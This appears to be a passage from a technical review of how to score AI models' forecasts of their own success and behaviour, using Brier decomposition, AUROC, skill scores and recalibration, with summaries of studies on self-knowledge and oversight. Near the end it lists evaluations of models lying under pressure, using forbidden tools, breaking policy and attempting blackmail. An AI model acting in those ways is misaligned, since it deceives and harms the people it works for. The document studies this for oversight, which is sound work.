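AUROC depends on whether higher forecasts go with more successes, while resolution depends only on whether different forecasts go with different success rates. Suppose an agent forecasts 0 before each of its 45 successes and 1 before each of its 55 failures. Its AUROC of 0, reliability term of 1 and Brier score of 1 are all the worst possible. But its resolution is 0.2475, the maximum for a 45% success rate, because the forecasts separate every success from every failure. An overseer who noticed the pattern could reverse each forecast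 and be right every time.

The base rate affects resolution but not AUROC. Suppose the invented agent had ten times as many failures at each stated probability and the same number of successes. Its AUROC would still be 0.68, but its base rate would fall to 7.6 per cent and its resolution from 0.0300 to 0.0022. Prati and Johari (2026) explain in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are distributed among the successes and among the failures, while the Brier score also depends on how common successes are. AUROC is therefore more suitable for comparing agents with different base rates. But it can make forecasts of a rare event look more informative than they are in practice, because the event may only occasionally follow even the highest forecasts.

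The two measures can also rank forecasters differently when the base rate is the same. Suppose that two agents each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 50:

| | Tasks with high forecast | Successes | Tasks with low forecast | Successes | AUROC | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 20 | 80 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.0625 |
| Agent B | 50 | 36 | 50 | 14 | 0.72 | 0.0484 |

Agent B has the higher AUROC, but Agent A has the higher resolution, because it identifies a small group of tasks on which it always succeeds. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, favour Murphy's resolution term for choosing between forecasters. They prove that the Gini score, which is closely related to AUROC, weights errors differently for different forecasters, so it doesn't measure them all by the same standard. For an overseer, Agent A would be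 better for finding tasks that need no checking, and Agent B for dividing the work into two equal halves.

### Errors from binning

The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all the forecasts in a bin are equal. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that bins containing different forecasts require two more terms. Within each bin, one measures the variance of the forecasts, and the other depends on the covariance between forecasts and outcomes.

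Suppose a researcher puts the invented agent's forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 into one bin. The reliability term falls from 0.0615 to 0.0596 and the resolution term from 0.0300 to 0.0225, because the wider bin combines cases with success rates of 60 and 40 per cent. The three terms now combine to give 0.2846 instead of 0.279. The two extra terms account for the difference, since 0.0169 − 0.0225 = −0.0056.

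In an example with 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25 per cent with very few bins. They suggest including the extra terms in resolution, which makes it less sensitive to bin width. For the invented agent, this would raise the resolution from 0.0225 to 0.0281, close to the original 0.0300. Giving each stated probability its own bin avoids the problem.

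### Errors from small samples

As with ECE, small samples usually inflate both the reliability term and the resolution term, because random errors in different bins can't cancel. Suppose a forecaster picks one of ten probabilities at random for each of 100 tasks, with a base rate of 0.45. Its forecasts contain no information, but their measured resolution would average 0.022, almost three-quarters of the invented agent's. With three probabilities instead of ten, the average would be 0.005. If all 100 forecasts were different and each had its own bin, every observed frequency would be 0 or 1, and the measured resolution would be the maximum possible.

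Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard formulas overestimate the reliability term and underestimate the uncertainty term, while the error in the resolution term can go either way. The resolution term tends to be too low when there are few bins and the true success rates in them are close to 0 or 1. They propose a correction that reduces these errors, but show that no correction can remove them entirely. For the invented agent, a correction of this kind changes the reliability term from 0.0615 to 0.055, the resolution term from 0.0300 to 0.026 and the uncertainty term from 0.2475 to 0.250, which leaves the Brier score at 0.279.

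These errors also make recalibration look better than it is. Bröcker (2012) warns in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* that the standard decomposition overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. The recalibrated score of 0.2175 comes from testing the observed frequencies on the same 100 tasks that produced them. On new tasks of the same kind, an overseer who used those frequencies should expect a score of about 0.23.

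A correction for bias does not remove random error, so the terms also need error bounds. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) provides formulas for them. A similar approximation gives the invented agent's resolution a standard error of about 0.015, half the estimate. The evidence that the resolution is above zero is much stronger, because uninformative forecasts with the same three values would produce a resolution of 0.03 or more in only about one in 400 samples. So 100 forecasts are enough to show that this agent can tell its tasks apart, but not to measure how well it does so.

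### Comparing two models

When forecasters answer the same questions, their Brier scores share the same uncertainty term, so the scores differ only because of reliability and resolution. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use this to analyse AI agents that forecast events on prediction markets. An agent can beat the market price through better resolution, better reliability or both.

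Comparing models by Brier score doesn't work for self-forecasts, because each model forecasts its own behaviour. Even if two models attempt the same tasks, they succeed at different rates and so have different uncertainty terms. Suppose one model succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks and always forecasts 0.95. Its Brier score is 0.0475, although its forecasts have no resolution. Another model succeeds on half of the tasks and makes perfectly reliable forecasts with a resolution of 0.15. Its Brier score is 0.10, about twice as high, but its forecasts are far more useful for deciding which tasks to give it.

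The same problem arises when one model attempts two sets of tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's success rates of 42.0 and 21.6 per cent on the two terminal benchmarks give uncertainty terms of 0.244 and 0.169. Its Brier score could therefore be 0.075 lower on the harder benchmark even if it forecast no better. Raw Brier scores are not comparable between models, or between benchmarks for the same model. Researchers should report the three terms separately, or use a skill score, which compares each model's forecasts with a baseline for its own behaviour.

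### Three signals of confidence

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, October 2026) shows how much one can miss by looking only at calibration error. It compares three ways to estimate whether a model's answer is correct, using five small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of questions on general knowledge and mathematics.

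- **Stated confidence:** the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted the label to a probability.
- **Internal probe:** a simple classifier read the model's internal activations before it answered. The researchers had trained it to predict whether repeated answers to the question would disagree.
- **Agreement:** the model answered each question ten times, and the researchers measured how far the answers agreed in meaning.

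Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst. The results did not support this. The expected calibration errors were 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the internal probe and 0.043 for agreement, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. However, each signal was available for a different set of questions. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the 842 questions that had all three signals:

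| Signal | ECE | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

On these questions, agreement had the worst ECE but twice the resolution of stated confidence. Choosing a signal by ECE alone would have meant choosing the least informative one. Agreement's advantage in resolution was five times as large as its disadvantage in reliability, so it had the best Brier score.

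Stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because it stayed close to the base rate of 28 per cent correct answers. After the researchers calibrated the signals separately for each model and question set, stated confidence never exceeded 50 per cent in nine of the ten combinations. This calibration also means that part of every signal's resolution comes from some question sets being easier than others, so the advantage of agreement within a single set could be more than twofold.

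The wording of the question also affected stated confidence. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, the numbers and the labels had a correlation of only 0.13. The models gave 90 or more in 87 per cent of cases. But in about a quarter of those cases, they skipped the question when a wrong answer would lose two points and a right one would earn one. The measured resolution of stated confidence may therefore apply only to one way of asking.

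### From answers to conduct

Ghosh and colleagues studied models' confidence in their answers, not forecasts of conduct such as refusing a request or breaking a rule. Their warning about ECE also applies to forecasts of conduct, because it follows from the arithmetic of the decomposition, which is the same for any probability forecast. The twofold difference in resolution may not hold for those forecasts, and larger models may be better at stating their confidence than the small ones in this study.

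Agreement can also be measured for conduct, by giving a model the same request ten times and counting how often it refuses. This would probably work better for conduct than for answers, because ten refusals are direct evidence that the model tends to refuse, whereas ten identical answers can all be wrong. Repeated trials measure behaviour directly, though, so they aren't self-forecasts. They also take a lot of time and compute when each task lasts hours, and they are risky when actions can't be undone.

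The decomposition also works for yes-or-no forecasts of conduct, if "I will refuse" counts as 1 and "I will comply" as 0. In the earlier example, a model refuses 40 requests out of 100, and forecasts refusal for all 40 and for 19 of the others. Its Brier score is the same as its error rate, 0.19:

Brier score = 0.061 − 0.111 + 0.240 = 0.190

The resolution is 46 per cent of the maximum, compared with 12 per cent for the invented agent. Recalibration would lower the Brier score to about 0.13.

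For yes-or-no forecasts, AUROC is the average of the hit rate and the share of answered requests that the model forecast it would answer. The figures in Gondil's refusal study imply an AUROC of about 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and between 0.84 and 0.89 for Llama, although GPT-5.2's forecast accuracy was 9 percentage points higher.

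## Skill: whether the forecast beats the base rate

A skill score measures how much a forecast improves on a simple alternative, called the baseline. For the Brier score, the formula is:

Skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0. Skill is negative when the baseline would have done better. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) defines skill more generally as the forecast's improvement over the baseline divided by a perfect forecast's improvement over it. For the Brier score, the two definitions are the same because a perfect forecast scores zero.

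The usual baseline is to forecast the base rate every time. The comparison matters because a model can get a low Brier score simply because the event is common. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a model forecast whether a community would use a new word in a given year, and had a Brier score of 0.067. The event happened in 90.2 per cent of cases, so always forecasting 90.2 per cent would have scored 0.088. The model's skill was therefore about 0.24.

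### Skill, reliability and resolution

Always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term. Substituting Murphy's decomposition into the formula gives:

Skill = 1 − (reliability term − resolution term + uncertainty term) / uncertainty term

Skill = (resolution term − reliability term) / uncertainty term

A forecaster beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. For the invented agent with 100 forecasts, the skill is (0.0300 − 0.0615) / 0.2475 = −0.13. Perfect recalibration would remove the reliability term and raise the skill to 0.0300 / 0.2475 = 0.12.

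A forecaster that always states the same probability, c, has no resolution. With a base rate of ō, its skill is:

Skill = −(c − ō)² / [ō(1 − ō)]

This is zero if c equals the base rate and negative otherwise. An agent that forecasts a 99 per cent chance of success for every task has a skill of −3.5 if it succeeds on 22 per cent of tasks, but −0.03 if it succeeds on 95 per cent. As agents become more capable, their forecasting skill can therefore rise almost to zero even if they learn nothing about which tasks they will fail. Only positive skill is evidence that the forecasts add information beyond the success rate.

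### Choosing the baseline

A single base rate can be too easy to beat when the tasks are mixed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a set of 100 questions, 50 with a base rate of 50 per cent and 50 with a base rate of 5 per cent. Always forecasting the overall base rate of 27.5 per cent would score 0.199. A forecaster who knew only each question's group, and gave that group's base rate, would score 0.149. That is a skill of 0.25, although the forecaster can't tell any two questions in the same group apart.

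The same thing could happen if a researcher combined short exam questions with day-long programming jobs. A model would show skill simply by giving lower forecasts for the long jobs. That may be useful to an overseer who doesn't know which tasks are hard, but it adds nothing for one who already has a success rate for each kind of task. Calculating skill separately for each kind avoids the problem.

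Researchers normally calculate the base rate from the same cases they use to score the forecasts, which gives the baseline a small advantage. An overseer can't do this in advance, but could estimate the base rate from earlier tasks of the same kind. With m earlier tasks, the baseline's expected Brier score is the uncertainty term multiplied by 1 + 1/m. Ten tasks would make the score only 10 per cent worse, so a model with a skill well below −0.1 would do worse than even this very rough estimate.

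With more records, an overseer could use a stronger baseline, such as the success rate on similar past tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* tested this in September 2026 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Across four models, the confidence stated after finishing a task had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.86 for an estimate based on the outcomes of past tasks. Forecasts made before starting a task might compare differently.

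### Recalibration and Platt scaling

Recalibrating from a table of observed frequencies works badly if some stated values are rare, and it can't be done for a value the agent has never used.

Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, fits a smooth curve instead. A common version for stated probabilities is:

log[q / (1 − q)] = a + b × log[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the stated probability and q is the recalibrated one. The researcher chooses a and b to make the past outcomes as likely as possible. If a is negative, it lowers every forecast that starts at or above 0.5. If b is between 0 and 1, it brings high and low forecasts closer together.

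For the invented agent, the best fit is a = −0.88 and b = 0.61. The curve turns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 into 0.61, 0.35 and 0.20, and the skill is again about 0.12. It would also turn a forecast of 0.8, which the agent never made, into 0.49. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs fewer past cases than a table with many entries. The formula is undefined for forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, so a researcher has to replace them first with values such as 0.01 and 0.99.

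As long as b is positive, Platt scaling doesn't change AUROC, and it can't add resolution. If an agent says 99 per cent every time, Platt scaling can at best turn every forecast into the base rate, which gives a skill of zero.

Researchers need to test recalibration on new cases, where the invented agent's skill after Platt scaling would probably be about 0.09 instead of 0.12. A common test is cross-validation. Researchers split the cases into, say, five parts, fit the recalibration on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat this until each part has been scored once.

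*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) used cross-validation in September 2026 to test several signals of success from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small programming model. One signal came from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output, after recalibration. Another method used the model's internal activations. The skill scores below follow from the published Brier scores and success rates:

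| Tasks | Success rate | Skill from output probabilities | Skill from internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 33.5% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Database queries | 71.3% | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Python | 51.0% | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The output probabilities were close to calibrated on two of the three sets, with expected calibration errors of about 0.02, but barely improved on the base rate. Their resolution was too low for recalibration to help much more. The activations contained much more information about whether the model had succeeded, though neither is a forecast the model stated itself.

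### When the tasks or the model change

Cross-validation tests recalibration on new cases from the same source, but an overseer may want to apply the recalibration to a different kind of task. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses a harder test, fitting a predictor of correct answers on one of four question sets, freezing it, and scoring it on another, for all twelve train-test pairs.

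*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (May 2026) found that recalibration transferred well between question sets when the model's bias was similar in both. When the biases differed more, recalibration fitted on the target set usually did better, but recalibration fitted on another set occasionally beat it, because a set with a strong, consistent bias can yield a clearer correction than a set with a weak one.

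The terminal tasks that Suvarna and colleagues studied in October 2026 show what can happen to self-forecasts. The mean forecasts below are the published success rates plus the published overconfidence:

| Model | Benchmark | Mean forecast | Success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Easier | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Harder | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Easier | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
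| Tmax-9B | Harder | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Easier | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Harder | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

Each model's overconfidence barely changed between the two benchmarks. If an overseer had tested Qwen3.5-9B only on the easier one and subtracted 38 points from its forecasts on the harder one, the corrected forecasts would have been too high by 3 points on average. The success rate from the easier benchmark, 42 per cent, would have been too high by 20 points. So self-forecasts can be more useful than a base rate when the tasks change and the overseer doesn't yet know the new base rate. This evidence comes from only two sets of similar tasks, and larger changes in the tasks could affect overconfidence more.

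Changing the model did much more damage. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal tasks, yet it was 16 points less overconfident on the easier benchmark. A correction learned from Qwen3.5-9B would have made Tmax-9B's forecasts about 16 points too low. Overseers should therefore recalibrate after every model update, even one that keeps the same architecture.

### Coding agents and their own success

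A February 2026 study of coding agents directly compared forecasts made at different stages. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software jobs that runs tests to check whether the agent's code changes work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35 per cent of the tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 22 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 27 per cent.

The researchers asked each model for its chance of success before, during and after the work. For the later estimates, they asked the model either to review its proposed solution in the ordinary way or to search it for bugs. Confidence fell during the work, but the fall helped little in predicting which attempts would succeed.

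The skill scores in this table are calculated from the study's rounded Brier scores and base rates. The last column shows the scores recalculated after subtracting each agent's average overconfidence from all its forecasts.

| Agent | Stage | Mean forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Skill | Skill without average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.09 |
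| | After, ordinary review | 74% | 0.58 | 0.40 | −0.76 | −0.09 |
| | After, bug search | 61% | 0.55 | 0.31 | −0.36 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | −3.5 | −0.03 |
| | After, ordinary review | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| | After, bug search | 62% | 0.57 | 0.51 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | −0.73 | −0.03 |
| | After, ordinary review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.83 | −0.24 |
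| | After, bug search | 47% | 0.64 | 0.26 | −0.32 | −0.12 |

Every set of forecasts did worse than always stating the agent's success rate. In forecasts made before the work began, nearly all of the loss came from average overconfidence. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, forecast success on almost every task but failed on 78 per cent of them. Subtracting the average bias brings all three agents' skill close to zero. The published figures are rounded, so GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.09 could be as low as about 0.05, and the two values of −0.03 could be slightly positive.

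Even in the best case, the forecasts were far from beating the base rate. After the bug search, Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident by 20 percentage points, which alone adds 0.20² = 0.04 to its reliability term. Its forecasts would have needed a resolution of at least 0.04 to offset this. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow two normal curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.64 at this base rate corresponds to a resolution of about 0.01. Perfect recalibration would then raise its skill to only about 0.05.

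There were too few successes to be certain that the forecasts had any resolution. For forecasts made before the work, a standard approximation gives 95 per cent intervals for AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.74 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.39 to 0.67 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 to 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers found that these forecasts tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review afterwards, which is surprising because the reviewer has more information. But the intervals are too wide to be confident in this difference for any single agent.

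Combining forecasts improved AUROC but lowered skill. Taking the higher of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts from before and after the work raised its AUROC to 0.68, the highest in the study. It also raised average overconfidence to 44 points, which reduced skill to −0.80. The combined forecast is therefore better for ranking tasks, but either of the original forecasts is better as a probability.

Models may be overconfident after finishing a task because they favour their own solutions. The researchers tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge each other's solutions as well as their own. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions an average of 74 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. But Gemini 3 Pro gave its own solutions 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent, so favouring its own work can't explain its overconfidence.

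### Lower confidence or better information

Asking for bugs gave the best calibration for all three agents. The researchers checked whether the request had lowered confidence equally on every task or more on the tasks that the agent failed.

A uniform fall in confidence changes only the reliability term. If an agent lowers every forecast by 20 points, tasks that shared a forecast still share one, so the resolution and the AUROC stay the same. An overseer with past records could make that correction without a bug search. A larger fall on tasks the agent fails is more valuable, because it can separate tasks that had similar forecasts and so increase the resolution.

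GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on successes and failures. Confidence fell more on failures for Gemini 3 Pro, whose AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57, and for Claude Opus 4.5, whose AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. The bug search therefore seems to have given these two agents some new information, although both increases could be due to chance.

The Brier scores give a less favourable picture. The squared average overconfidence is one part of the Brier score, so it's possible to calculate how much of each improvement came from a lower average forecast:

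| Agent | Improvement in Brier score | Part from lower average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Most or all of the improvement therefore came from lower confidence, even for the two agents whose AUROC rose. The bug search also left a second problem that lowering the forecasts can't fix. After the ordinary review, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.42, so many were near 0 or 1, but they were almost unrelated to the outcomes. This is why its skill remains at −1.0 even without the average bias. Platt scaling with a small value of b could fix much of this by bringing the forecasts closer together.

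### Results for newer models

Later results also support correcting stated confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence. All three gave probabilities well above the success rates. The paper concludes that the scores are useful for ranking cases but need recalibration before they can be interpreted as probabilities.

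The October 2026 results of Suvarna and colleagues imply skill scores of about −0.06 for GLM-5.2, −0.2 for Tmax-9B and −0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B on the easier benchmark. GLM-5.2 comes much closer to the base rate than the three agents in the February study, but this isn't good evidence that self-forecasts have improved. The tasks were different, and GLM-5.2 succeeded on 73 per cent of them, which left less room for overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found in December 2025 that newer and larger models mostly weren't better at forecasting their own success, although Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

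*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) reported that coding agents were right only 53 per cent of the time when judging whether finished code was correct. The models tested, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, didn't know who had written the code. They judged the code after it was written, so the result doesn't show whether they can forecast success beforehand. But it suggests that newer models still have the problem with ordinary reviews that appeared in the February study.

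### Tasks that combine two domains

A model might accurately predict how well it will do at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but not at a task that needs both. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this in April 2026 with 16 models from eight developers. The main experiment had 112 tasks covering all 28 pairs of eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. In a fresh conversation, each model rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that it would answer a task correctly.

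Wang measured the results with the compositional calibration error (CCE). For each task, this takes the gap between forecast and accuracy on the combined task, and subtracts the gap for the first of its two domains alone:

CCE = average of (|forecast − accuracy| on combined task − |forecast − accuracy| in first domain)

A positive CCE is meant to show that a model forecasts its performance less accurately when it has to combine domains. The values ranged from 0.434 (95 per cent interval 0.350 to 0.518) for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.758 (0.673 to 0.829) for Mixtral 8x22B. Wang concludes that predicting performance on combined tasks "fails universally".

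The CCE may exaggerate the failure. If each model attempted each task once, its accuracy on a task was either 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a large gap. Suppose a model succeeds on half the combined tasks and forecasts 50 per cent for each. Its forecasts are perfectly reliable and have a skill of zero, but the gap is 0.5 on every task. Its gap for the single domain might be only 0.1, because that accuracy is an average over many questions. Its CCE would then be 0.4, close to the lowest values in the study.

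The stronger evidence is that every model was overconfident by at least 19 percentage points on the combined tasks, with mean confidence above 73 per cent and accuracy below 54 per cent. A model that always forecast 73 per cent and was right 54 per cent of the time would have a skill of −0.15. Some models could have done better, because the two averages don't measure how much resolution the forecasts had. Most of the 16 were also older models with public weights, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model.

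Wang also tested whether models act on what they know about their own weaknesses, by measuring how often a model went ahead without help in a weak domain and got the answer wrong. The average rate was 60.0 per cent normally and 60.5 per cent when the models could see their own scores for each domain. It fell to 14.3 per cent when an external system used those scores to decide which parts of a task the model could handle alone.

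This might suggest that an overseer should ignore self-forecasts and use past success rates for each domain. Wang also compared two ways of choosing which work to send for help, sending the same share each time. Choosing by domain left no failures in weak domains, while choosing by stated confidence left a failure rate of 31.7 per cent there. But the first result was guaranteed, because that method sent all work in weak domains for help. The measure also leaves out failures in strong domains, so the comparison doesn't show which method would prevent more failures overall.

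*LADDER* (October 2026) made a fairer comparison. It used a model's results on four questions in each subject to predict its performance on the next four, and compared those predictions with ones based on the model's overall accuracy. Separate success rates for each subject beat the overall rate in two of six configurations, and the models' own assessments of each subject beat it in one. With only four questions, a measured success rate can easily be wrong by 25 percentage points, which may explain why the separate rates rarely helped. The models' own assessments didn't depend on those small samples, but they rarely helped either.

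## Whether the forecast is about the model itself

A self-forecast can beat the base rate without using any information specific to the model that made it. Suppose a model refuses 30 requests out of 100. Every AI assistant would refuse 25 of the requests because they are plainly dangerous, and every assistant would answer another 65 because they are harmless. The other ten are borderline, and this model refuses five of them. A forecaster who knows how assistants behave in general, but nothing about this model, could give refusal a probability of 1 for the dangerous requests, 0 for the harmless ones and 0.5 for the borderline ones. The Brier score would be 10 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.025, compared with 0.21 for always forecasting the base rate, which gives a skill of 0.88.

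Only the ten borderline requests can show whether the model's forecasts draw on information about itself. A forecast based on general knowledge of assistants is still useful to an overseer if the model behaves like other assistants. But it will fail when the model behaves differently, for example because its training went wrong, and that is when an overseer most needs a warning.

### Four harder baselines

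Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can predict things about itself that an outside observer with the same information cannot. Testing for this requires baselines that are harder to beat than the base rate.

One way to check whether a forecast is about the model itself is to compare it with a second model's forecast of the same behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access should judge its own state better than a second model that sees the same prompt and output. If the second model does as well, the useful information was in the prompt and output.

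 The comparison should run in both directions, because otherwise the target model might win only by being the better forecaster.

The model can also answer the same question about "capable AI agents in general", so that only the subject of the forecast changes. If the general answer fits the model's behaviour equally well, asking the model about itself added nothing.

Other models' forecasts of their own behaviour are a more unusual baseline, because they aren't about the target model. If they match the target's behaviour as well as its own forecast does, all the forecasts probably describe a typical assistant.

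The last baseline is other models' measured behaviour, averaged for each kind of case. It is usually the hardest to beat, but researchers have to run those models on the same cases. A self-forecast could be less accurate than this average and still contain some information about the model, so researchers should check whether combining the two predicts the model's behaviour better than the average alone.

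### Models trained to forecast their own responses

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known evidence for privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict one property of its response, such as the second letter, whether the response would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. They then checked the prediction against the model's response to the prompt in a separate run.

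At first, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, which means training it further, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They tested it on sets of prompts that the training had not included, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second model on the same number of facts about the first:

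| Model being forecast | Its own accuracy | Other model's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 17 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3 70B) | 13 points |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of training examples can't easily explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

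The trained models could also estimate, to some extent, probabilities that their training had not covered. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70 per cent of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, but Llama's calibration error on a question of this kind fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behaviour. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, had an error of 21.3.

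In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although it had received no new examples of self-forecasts.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then report its second letter, "u". Self-simulation would explain why the forecasts followed the changed behaviour, but it would also limit the method to short responses. The models did struggle to forecast features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model could forecast an hour of its own work.

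Another objection is that a model forecasts similar models better, and it is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that found no advantage for self-forecasts beyond this effect. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B came from different developers, so a model closely related to either might have forecast it much better than the other did. The paper nevertheless accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to access to their own learned concepts. It doesn't treat the result as evidence that models are aware of their own processing.

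Later tests disagree on whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. It also trained each model on the same kind of data about the other, and each predicted the other model as well as that model predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used training to improve models' answers about their own behaviour, but concluded that the gains may not come from privileged access. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, based on a benchmark designed to separate such access from what could be inferred from outside. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed.

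### Nine tests of behaviour

In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published a much larger test, which used all four of the harder baselines. It covered nine evaluations:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when a user objects
- choosing a wrong exam answer that earns more points
- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
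- breaking an airline's policy while handling bookings
- handing those bookings over to a human
- harmful actions such as blackmail in invented workplace scenarios

Six of the twelve model entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning turned on and off. Each evaluation measured how often a model did something under several conditions, such as different exam subjects. The researchers compared fifteen ways of predicting those rates. They chose the settings for each method using separate data and wrote down their main claims before scoring the test data.

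They scored each method by its correlation with the measured rates:

r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here fᵢ is the forecast rate under condition i, yᵢ is the measured rate, and f̄ and ȳ are their averages. A correlation of 1 means that the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates. A forecaster who gives the same rate for every condition scores zero.

Like AUROC, correlation ignores reliability. If a model forecasts rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and the measured rates are 50, 60 and 70, the correlation is 1, even though every forecast is 40 points too low. The table below therefore includes the average size of the errors and the average bias, both in percentage points. A negative bias means the forecasts were too low on average.

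| Information given | Source of the forecast | Correlation | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 | 27 | −7 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 | 23 | −9 |
| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 | 24 | −2 |
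| Exact test items | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 | 22 | −8 |
| None | Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | 18 | −1 |

From a description alone, the models could barely predict where they would behave better or worse. Seeing the exact items helped, but the question about AI agents in general worked about as well as the question about the model itself. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour of the self-forecast, so any benefit from asking about the model itself was probably small.

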